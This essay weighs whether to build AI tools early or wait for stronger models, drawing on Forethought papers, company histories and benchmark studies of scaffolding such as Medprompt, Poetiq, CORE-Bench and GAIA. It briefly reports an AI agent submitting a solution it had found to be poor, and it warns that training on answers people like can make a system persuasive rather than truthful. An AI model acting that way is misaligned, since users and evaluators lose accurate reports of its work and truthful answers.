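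Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's own response is to aim for shorter horizons. In the Forethought appendices, they note that the near future is easier to predict and that the underlying technology will have changed less by then. A team can also watch for a level of capability instead of going by a date, though Carlsmith mentions the worry that people may not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot.

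Some of the people best placed to know suspect that an important period is close. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories ask the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, because leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". "Could be close" is vague, and the signatories' own companies are doing the automating. Still, the statement makes a critical period more plausible in the next few years than in an average few years.

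### Speeding up AI in general

Work on a protective tool might also bring dangerous AI closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the size of this effect depends mostly on how near the tool is to the core of AI research.

A negotiation aid is far from it. Its success might increase excitement about AI and investment in it, which would speed up AI progress. It might also draw talented people away from making models more capable, which would slow progress down. They expect the net effect to be very small, so whether the tool is worth building depends on its direct benefits.

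Automating research is different because methods that work in one field may spread to others, so they would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. If the screening tool arrives three months earlier but the work also brings the dangerous capability forward by one month, the tool gains only two months on the capability. The chance of reversing the order in which they arrive then drops from about 10% to 6.6%. Everyone else preparing for the same danger also loses a month, which the calculation leaves out.

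This is awkward for the view, because automated alignment research, one of its most attractive candidates, is also among the closest to ordinary AI research. Carlsmith thinks the benefits justify a serious attempt, since safety work that depends on human labour could not keep up with automated capabilities research. But he also warns that it could speed up capabilities, and that companies could use the safety work as an excuse to push ahead. People who think any acceleration of AI is very harmful will accept fewer such projects, though Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that some would still be worthwhile on almost any view.

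### What happens when leads get shorter

A shorter lead is less likely to be in place when it matters. Suppose that one six-month critical period will start in the next five years, with every start date equally likely. A lead of *L* months somewhere in the middle of those years has a chance of (*L* + 6) ÷ 60 of overlapping with it, which is 15% for a three-month lead and 30% for a twelve-month lead. Those chances include overlaps of only a few days. The average overlap, counting cases with none, is proportional to the length of the lead. It is 0.3 months for the three-month lead and 1.2 months for the twelve-month lead.

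Fast AI progress could shorten leads at the very time when the argument depends on them. In 2026 Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* that as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to use enough computation will be able to build strong tools quickly. A year of engineering might then give a human team a lead of only weeks.

In the DNA example, the effect of faster progress depends on whether the head start shrinks too. If progress is four times as fast, the mean gap falls from 3 months to about three weeks, and the standard deviation falls from 12 months to 3. A head start that remained three months long would then reverse the order with a probability of 37%. If the head start also shrinks to about three weeks, the probability returns to 10%. Faster progress makes each month of head start more valuable, but it strengthens the case for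 early work only if head starts shrink more slowly than the gaps between capabilities.

A short head start may be enough where AI can't speed up the work much. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest investing in things that need human input or biological experiments, and in good datasets that remain usable when the models change. A trial that has to follow patients for six months takes that long however good the AI is, so starting it three months early still saves three months.

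Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also propose influencing who gets computing power. Once AI does most research, the first tools to arrive may be the ones that an AI company or government gives computing power to first. A funder could then gain more by persuading the people who control computing power to prioritise DNA screening than by having engineers write the software beforehand. An early version might still help persuade them, since Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that demonstrating an application can attract other people's resources to it.

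## The view that data, tests, users and trust outlast the model

People who hold the third view think that a new model leaves much of an application in place, and that it is therefore a mistake to ask, as the first two views do, whether the model replaces the tool as a whole. When a better model comes out, the team behind the negotiation aid may delete its prompts within a week. But it still has records of how thousands of disputes ended, practice cases with agreed standards, an arrangement with a local court, and mediators who have learned when to rely on the aid. The new model doesn't supply any of these, and it may make them more useful.

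### What becomes scarce when building is cheap

In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue for this view about tools that help people find out what is true. Weak models used to hold such tools back, and the larger obstacle now is that few people have done the development work. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect that as AI systems take over that work, the scarce things will be computing power, users' trust, and ways of checking whether a tool is any good.

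A small team can do little to stockpile computing power. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore suggest persuading AI companies, governments and big funders now that such tools matter, so that they spend on the tools later.

A small team can work on the problem of checking the quality of a tool's output. Running a program usually shows whether it works, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of a difficult concept has clarified it or only feels satisfying. Training a system on answers that people like could make it persuasive instead of truthful. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think most tools can become fairly useful without solving this problem, by relying on the model's general good sense, but they expect trouble when someone tries to make a tool excellent.

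One remedy is to pay people for their judgement, which takes up a growing share of the cost as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose the negotiation aid costs $1 million to build, including $100,000 to pay experienced mediators to grade sample settlements. If AI cuts the other costs by 90%, the total falls to $190,000, and more than half of that goes to the mediators. A team that already has their grades still saves only $100,000, but the time it saves may matter more. Mediators have few free hours, so a rival could have its software ready in a day and then wait months for the grades.

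This is why Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend starting on work that happens at human speed. A team could collect expert judgements about what wise decisions look like, or record researchers' discussions over several years for a future system that automates their kind of research. More AI labour may not speed up either task much.

### When people trust the wrong tool

Early trust can also do harm. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre tool that arrives first may keep its users after better ones exist. Its owner also has a commercial reason to make the tool's answers favour it over its rivals. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call this trust lock-in. They worry most about tools that judge which claims are misinformation, since a widely trusted one could influence what people believe about almost anything, including the tool itself. Finnveden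 noted in his earlier essay for Forethought that the compounding he hoped for can also run in reverse, so misplaced trust might not correct itself.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden don't think this is a reason to hold back. Some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and if everyone who worries about lock-in stays out, a less careful developer will have it. That is a good argument for careful developers going first, but it doesn't settle when they should launch. The first popular tool will be worse if it launches on a 2026 model than if it launches on a 2028 one. How much this matters depends on whether the owner keeps moving it to newer models and whether outsiders can find its faults. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want tools that outsiders can audit. They also suggest that organisations with good incentives but little money publish tests of other people's tools, which may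 cost less than building their own.

### Invention runs ahead of use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much broader version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through society. They argue that diffusion is limited by how fast people and institutions change, and that it took decades for technologies like electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

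Narayanan and Kapoor accept the bitter lesson as an observation about methods, but they write that for product development it "has never been even close to true". The software that recommends posts on social media uses increasingly general learning methods, yet the surrounding code can still come to around a million lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a model cannot read it.

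One of their examples shows why a test can be worth more than the tool it examines. A system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it internally. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect the infection. A hospital with its own trial procedure could catch this kind of error in the next system as well.

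When adoption is slow, an early builder can keep its head start even if its software is completely replaced. Suppose a court needs 18 months to get from a first trial of the negotiation aid to routine use. Team A starts its trial in month 12. Team B waits until month 24, when a new model has made the software almost free. Team A's court reaches routine use in month 30, a year before Team B's, even if none of the original code is left by then.

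The figures so far support both sides of the argument over how fast AI is spreading. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, only 18% of American firms used AI in any part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer. But the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a rise from 20% to 40% in two years in the share of American employees who use AI at work. Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts generative AI use at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of users use it daily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years, while many other sectors face substantial obstacles to adoption.

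Slow diffusion can also keep bad tools in place. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Some of this is reasonable caution, because simple models are easier to check. But it means a tool's long life is weak evidence that it is still the best available.

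### Nadella's learning loop

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave companies similar advice in a June 2026 essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*. He advised each company to build a "learning loop" on top of whatever models it uses. As staff use the AI system, the company records which answers worked. It also writes private tests based on the results it cares about, and builds practice environments where a model can learn from the company's real work. Nadella judges whether a company controls its own AI by whether it can replace the general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up.

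How much of the company's expertise survives such a swap depends on where the company stored it. If it fine-tuned a model on its records, that model becomes outdated when a better one appears, but the company can reuse the records, tests and practice environments with the new model. Nadella expects companies that build the loop early to have an advantage that is hard to copy, whatever new models can do.

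He offers no measurements for this, and Microsoft would profit if he is right. As the Miami Herald noted, Microsoft sells the platforms and developer tools that companies would use to switch between models. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* also points out a gap in the argument, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic are building families of products around their models. A company that keeps its records and workflows inside one of those products may find it much harder to switch models. Nadella himself warns that models can continuously absorb the expertise of the organisations that use them.

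### The Protein Data Bank and Lean's library

The Protein Data Bank is the best historical case for this view. Scientists founded it in 1971 to share the three-dimensional structures of proteins, each of which could take months or years of experiments to work out. It grew from seven structures to about 170,000 by 2020. The curators' rule of thumb is that reproducing a structure costs $100,000, which puts the cost of replacing the 2020 collection at about $17 billion. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the collection to train AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence. DeepMind had plenty of money and computing power, but it could not have run 170,000 laboratory experiments in the few years the project took.

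Biologists also had a test ready, a competition called CASP. Since 1994 its organisers had asked entrants every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Entrants couldn't tune their programs to unpublished answers, so AlphaFold 2's results in 2020 were convincing straight away. Researchers wrote and abandoned many prediction programs over those decades, but the archive lasted because its measurements of proteins don't depend on any prediction method.

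This example was picked with hindsight, though. The founders were not planning for deep learning, and nobody keeps a list of the scientific databases that AI systems never needed. A funder choosing what to collect today has to guess which measurements will matter.

Mathematics has a more recent example. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Since 2017, volunteers have been building Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. By late 2025 it had about two million lines. In 2026, mathematicians used Lean and Mathlib to check proofs that AI systems had written.

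Lean can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read. People then mainly need to confirm that the definitions are right and that the theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. This is much easier when the proof uses definitions that volunteers have already examined and agreed on, so the volunteers' work should become more valuable as AI systems write more and longer proofs.

The rest of the library may not keep its value as well. AI systems that can write proofs in Lean can also write library entries, so someone who needs a large collection of checked theorems may be able to generate much of it instead of waiting for volunteers. Getting mathematicians to agree on which definitions to use would take longer.

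### What happened to the companies

Jasper, which sold an AI tool for writing advertisements and blog posts, is the usual example of an application company that a general model crushed. Contrary Research dates the tool's first version to January 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, individuals and small businesses began replacing their $50 monthly Jasper subscriptions with ChatGPT, which was free or cost $20, according to Sacra's *AI writing goes enterprise*. Maginative's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows* reported that in 2023 Jasper cut its revenue forecast for the year by at least 30% and laid off staff.

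Jasper then rebuilt its product for large companies, which wanted text in a consistent brand voice, compliance checks, and ways for many people to work together. Everything-PR's *Jasper AI* describes this change but gives no source for its revenue figures. Jasper (2026) was still in business in December 2026, when it announced that the research firm Forrester had named it a leader in its market.

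Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, kept growing after it lost a large part of its product. By mid-2025 general models could reason about law well enough that Harvey scrapped the legal model it had fine-tuned, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $195M ARR* (2026). Harvey had grown from 40 customers to 235 during 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. It also placed legal engineers inside its customers' teams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). Its annualised revenue rose from $190 million in January 2026 to over $350 million in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Legal AI startup Harvey reportedly raising $500M at $15.5B valuation* (2026). By September, 80 of the 100 largest American law firms used its product, according to Harvey (2026). It had also released a legal benchmark and resumed training its own model, this time on top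 of an open one.

Cursor makes a code editor that first ran on other companies' models. It added its own coding model in late 2025 (The Decoder, *Anysphere's valuation has almost tripled in the last five months*). In August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI company xAI, bought Cursor's maker for shares worth $60 billion. According to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026), SpaceX told investors that programmers' daily work in Cursor yields structured information and quick feedback for training models. Cursor had users and data but wanted more computing power, because a shortage had limited how far it could scale its own models. That is close to what Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden predicted about the next bottleneck.

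| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | End of 2021 | $42.5 million | | Contrary Research |
| Jasper | Late 2023 | | About $1.2 billion (internal) | Maginative |
| Jasper | 2024 | $55 million (unsourced) | | Everything-PR |
| Harvey | February 2025 | Over $50 million | $3 billion | Fortune |
| Harvey | December 2025 | About $150 million | $8 billion | Sacra; Bloomberg Law |
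| Harvey | March 2026 | | $11 billion | Bloomberg Law |
| Harvey | August–September 2026 | Over $350 million | $15.5 billion | SiliconANGLE; Harvey |
| Cursor | November 2025 | Over $1 billion | $29.3 billion | The Decoder |
| Cursor | June–August 2026 | About $2.6 billion (business customers) | $60 billion | Nordqvist |

Software shares fell in February 2026 after Anthropic released its industry plug-ins. The fall may count against this view, but share prices reflect investors' guesses about many years of profit, so they can drop because investors expect more competition even while customers use the software as before. Harvey was directly exposed because one of the plug-ins did legal work, yet its valuation rose by more than a third between December and March. Two existing investors led the March round and had reasons to like a high price, but later revenue growth suggests the increase had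 some basis.

Jasper's history shows that having users isn't enough to protect a product. Its early customers could cancel in a minute and judge the quality of an advertisement by reading it. Law firms change suppliers more slowly because they have confidential files, established procedures and a lot to lose from a mistake. But lasting trust may not reflect quality. People leave a tool quickly when they can easily see that another is better, so trust is likely to last longest where users are least able to check a tool's quality, as with one that judges misinformation.

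Loyal customers matter less to a funder than to the company. If a law firm stays with Harvey because moving its files would be a nuisance, Harvey makes money, but the firm's clients are no better off than if the firm used an equally good rival. Sacra describes Legora as a direct competitor to Harvey. A set of expert judgements that anyone can use keeps its social value however many companies compete. A funder who wants lasting effects therefore has more reason to pay for public data and tests than to help one supplier keep its users.

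### What people learn from obsolete tools

Early work can also produce a team that knows what to do next. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the CASP competition in 2018. For the second, the researchers redesigned the system almost completely but kept what they had learned about proteins and about how their first approach failed. When SpaceX and Cursor began training models together in April 2026, Cursor contributed staff, technical documentation and workflows as well as data and code, according to Nordqvist.

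The evidence for this benefit is thin. Teams that later succeed are written about more often than teams that disband, and even among survivors it is hard to tell what the organisation retained. Jasper kept its name and some of its business after 2022, but it cut staff, changed its customers, and replaced its chief executive and chief technology officer. Experience can also mislead. A team that spent two years guiding a weak model through fixed steps has practised the habit that Cherny says developers should now drop.

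### If AI also makes the lasting parts cheap

Data, tests and adoption are lasting advantages only if they stay hard to get, and AI may make them easier to get too. For example, Claude did all the interviewing for Anthropic's office market, a job that would once have needed a team of researchers. AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own predictions for about 350,000 protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden themselves recommend designing ways for AI systems to create their own training data. If such a method works, it could make a hand-collected dataset unnecessary.

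AlphaFold's developers could train it on its own predictions only after training it on real structures, and biologists could check its predictions against new experiments. A negotiation model trained on disputes it generates and settlements it grades has no such check. If it wrongly predicts that people like to split everything evenly, each round of training could strengthen the error. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden raise the same worry about using AI systems as judges, because errors in the first system could grow as others learn from it.

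Asking users isn't an adequate substitute for measuring results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions.

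Switching may become easier as well. The same analysis credits the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner with the idea that advanced AI systems might fit themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and remove their own obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the technology, such as regulation or the need for several organisations to change together. But one of their own examples is of an obstacle that disappeared quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on a given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI removed that obstacle itself, and outside toolmakers whose business was guiding people to the right model would have lost that business.

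In the court example, suppose that better AI doubles the speed of trials from month 24. Team A's trial has six months left at that point, so it finishes in month 27, and Team B's finishes in month 33. The lead falls from twelve months to six. If the court's rules require a full 18-month trial however good the software is, Team A keeps its twelve-month lead.

The safest things to collect early are therefore those that depend on time passing. A team must wait two years to find out whether people still keep to an agreement two years after signing it, even though a model can read a million settlements in an afternoon. A team that wants those records in 2028 has to choose its cases and get the parties' permission in 2026, before it knows what the models of 2028 will need.

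## Do newer models make scaffolding unnecessary?

People on all sides of the question expect scaffolding to go out of date faster than the rest of a tool. Researchers have now run enough experiments to check this, and the most useful ones test the same scaffolding with an older model and a newer one.

### Prompts that a later model overtook

The best-documented case comes from medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (November 2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues introduced Medprompt, a way of questioning OpenAI's GPT-4 that involved no medical training. They tested it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

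For each new question, Medprompt searches a database for similar practice questions and shows them to the model as worked examples. The examples include step-by-step reasoning, which prompts the model to reason the same way. GPT-4 wrote this reasoning itself, and the researchers threw out any example where it reached the wrong answer. Medprompt then asks the question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

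GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with five fixed examples. With Medprompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2%, which nearly halved the errors. It also made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised medical model at the time.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave it the questions with a plain prompt, and it scored 96.0%. It also cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Having seen the questions in training can't fully explain the result, because o1-preview also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7% on that exam.

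The researchers also tested Medprompt's parts separately on o1-preview. Adding five worked examples to the prompt significantly lowered the model's MedQA score, perhaps because the examples confused it. Prompting it to reason step by step was unnecessary because it already did so, and OpenAI advised against it. But voting over several answers still helped on every benchmark they tried.

This is strong evidence for absorption, partly because some of the researchers who built Medprompt later reported that a plain model had beaten it. But Medprompt stayed useful after a routine model upgrade. GPT-4o, a newer model of the older kind, scored 84.4% with a plain prompt and about 92% with Medprompt, so the technique still removed around half of its errors. Medprompt lost most of its value only when OpenAI trained a model to do what earlier models had to be prompted to do.

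Even then, Medprompt remained useful to people with less money. Running all 1,273 MedQA questions through GPT-4o with Medprompt cost roughly $50 and gave about 92% accuracy, while o1-preview with voting cost roughly $500 and reached 96%.

### A loop that still worked on the next model

The benchmark ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that people can solve without training. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

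These puzzles suit a kind of scaffolding called a refinement loop. Typically, the model proposes a rule, the scaffolding tests it on the example pairs, and the model uses the errors to revise it. The loop stops when a rule fits all the examples. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified that a loop built by the company Poetiq raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

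ARC Prize published that result on 5 December. On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Its Thinking version scored 52.9% on the verified test, up from its predecessor's 17.6%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that this version cost $1.90 a puzzle and that the more expensive Pro version scored 54.2% at $15.72. An unaided model had matched Poetiq's loop in under a week, at about half the price.

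In February 2026 an unaided model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored far higher, reaching 84.6% according to IntuitionLabs. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) states that ARC Prize verified the model's ARC-AGI-2 results on puzzles that aren't public. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Plain GPT-5.2 caught up with the first version of Poetiq's system almost at once, but Poetiq could use the new model too. With the system around it, GPT-5.2's score rose to 75%, according to the technology site Geeky Gadgets. That is about 22 points above the plain model, close to the 23 points the system had added to Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq ran this later test on the public puzzles, so it is weaker evidence than the result ARC Prize verified, but it gives no sign that the system's advantage over the plain model had shrunk.

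*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) notes that Poetiq also reported similar gains when it moved the loop to Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle. The loop depended on having example pairs to check against, which every puzzle supplies and a negotiation does not, rather than on one model's quirks.

ARC-AGI-2 may also make absorption look faster than it usually is. All four leading American AI companies had begun reporting ARC scores when they released models, so they had an incentive to do well on it. ARC Prize found Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although neither the code nor the benchmark was mentioned in the prompt. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell whether that was deliberate. AI companies have much less reason to train on the problems that a small tool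 for mediators is meant to solve.

### Simpler tools for coding

Coding tools show absorption in a different way, because developers have been able to remove scaffolding without losing much.

John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton released SWE-agent in 2024. It gave a model special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and rejected edits that would break a program's syntax. On a set of 300 real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line. In 2025 the team released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only the ordinary command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of a different set of 500 problems, close to what the full SWE-agent achieved with the same model. The special commands added little once a model could use the ordinary command line well.

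In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the AI companies' own coding tools do better than the two general scaffolds it normally uses. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model fails half the time. In ReAct, the first of the general scaffolds, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, the second, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

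METR used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare ReAct with Claude Code, and GPT-5 to compare Triframe with OpenAI's Codex. It resampled the results many times to see how much luck could matter. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models either.

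The test may partly explain this result. Programmers usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex and correct them, whereas METR's tasks had no human user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering the user further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also thought that small changes to how it ran both tools might have improved their performance moderately. The result still counts against the idea that elaborate scaffolding makes a model much more capable when it works alone, but it doesn't show that programmers get nothing from the commercial tools.

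### Large gaps with recent models

Other experiments have found that scaffolding still matters a great deal. In one of them, the tool that made the difference was Claude Code.

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, a standard scaffold built by the benchmark's researchers. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the model in Claude Code, and the benchmark's team checked the results. Their December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the score rose to 78%. The score was 95% after the team corrected grading errors and dropped one impossible task.

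Results for the other models suggest what happened.

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 did worse in CORE-Agent than Opus 4.1 had, although it is the better model. The team suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If so, Sutton's complaint about building knowledge into research methods would also apply to tools. The team also suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, an advantage that outside toolmakers can't copy.

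CORE-Bench and METR used the same model and the same commercial tool, but their results seem to conflict. One possible explanation is that Claude Code is about as good as a simple loop and CORE-Agent had become worse than one. This is a guess, because nobody ran all three on the same tasks. If it is right, much of the gap on CORE-Bench came from abandoning an old scaffold, and a team could have got most of the improvement by removing parts of it.

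The most careful evidence against absorption comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. Starace published his predictions and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. He planned 6,255 runs, with five models in three scaffolds making three attempts at each of 139 questions, and completed 5,907 of them.

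The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out. The third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the choice of scaffold. The Claude models fitted that prediction on GAIA's easier questions but not on the harder ones.

| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier questions | Harder questions |
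|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. Models from other companies depended less on the scaffold. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figures leave out runs that failed because of a software fault at Anthropic's end. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points.

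Two features of the study probably exaggerate what scaffolding adds. ReAct had different tools from the other scaffolds, such as a web browser instead of a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools. The two scaffolds that shared the same tools gave Opus similar gains. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. In the Medprompt experiments, built-in reasoning had replaced a good deal of scaffolding. Making a model write a plan should help more when its built-in reasoning is off, and most people who use these models for hard tasks leave it on.

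Even with these problems, the study is hard to reconcile with Cherny's rule that scaffolding adds 10–20% and the next model erases the gain. Opus 4.7 was a recent model when Starace tested it, and the choice of scaffold still made a large difference to its performance.

### Savings in cost

Scaffolding can also matter when accuracy barely changes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev), a study presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested two Chinese models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing, such as running out of turns or sitting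 idle, that was the same with both models.

A 40-fold difference in cost is easily enough to decide whether a charity can afford to run a tool for everyone who needs it. It also gives a team that has just moved to a better model a reason to check whether scaffolding that no longer improves the answers is saving money or wasting it.

In medicine, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis and keep track of costs. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the system had to ask for each piece of information. OpenAI's o3 model alone reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases. With the panel it reached 79.9%, and the simulated cost of the tests it ordered fell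 from about $7,850 to $2,400 a case. A version of the panel that spent nearly as much on tests as o3 did alone reached 85.5%.

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy therefore came from o3, which is easy to miss when comparing its score only with doctors' scores. The panel mainly reduced the number of tests ordered. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average, so weaker models generally gained more from it.

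### The memory settings that tripled a score

ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize used very plain scaffolding so that scores would reflect the models and not the skill of the people who built the scaffolding.

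In July, OpenAI's staff looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also cut off the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long record instead of deleting the start. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

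A stronger model didn't make these settings unnecessary. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the later model scored 62.7% on non-public games with the standard scaffold at its highest effort, and 98.6% with OpenAI's memory features. At low effort the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The runs with memory were also cheaper.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that a benchmark underrated its models, but ARC Prize ran the later test itself. The gains are real, but they add little support to the case for building early. OpenAI trained its models to work with a memory of their own reasoning, and the plain scaffold removed that memory. Any developer can restore it with two settings, so an outside team has nothing to build and gains no lead.

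### How a scaffold can expire while scaffolding still helps

The table puts together the cases where people tried the same addition on an earlier and a later model.

| Addition | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Medprompt's worked examples | Helped GPT-4 | Lowered o1-preview's score |
| Medprompt's voting | Helped GPT-4 | Helped o1-preview |
| Poetiq's loop | +23 points, Gemini 3 Pro | About +22 points, GPT-5.2 |
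| CORE-Agent in place of Claude Code | Almost +10 points, Opus 4.1 | −36 points, Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI's memory features | +25 points, GPT-5.6 Sol | +36 points, GPT-6 Astra |

The additions that stopped being useful told the model how to do the task. Worked examples and detailed instructions supply knowledge the model lacks, and once a newer model has that knowledge, they are at best a distraction. The additions that lasted provided something even a more capable model can't get within a single answer, such as another attempt, a test of its last attempt, or a record of earlier attempts. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and people tend to write up striking results. But the pattern also fits Claude Code, whose developers deleted most of its instructions and kept its tools.

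Difficulty explains much of the rest. Suppose a mediator ranks 100 disputes from easiest to hardest, and the aid's scaffolding lets a model settle the next 20 beyond those it can settle alone. A model that settles the easiest 50 alone settles 70 with the scaffolding. The next model settles 70 alone, which matches the original aid, but it settles 90 with the scaffolding. A model that settles 95 alone gains only 5, because only 5 are left, and one that settles all 100 gains nothing.

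If the mediator then brings in 100 harder disputes, the same scaffolding may add 20 again. Starace's results for Opus look like this, with almost no gap on the easier questions and a large gap on the harder ones. The model assumes that *s* stays the same as AI models improve. That was roughly true of Poetiq's loop across one change of AI model, but clearly untrue of CORE-Agent.

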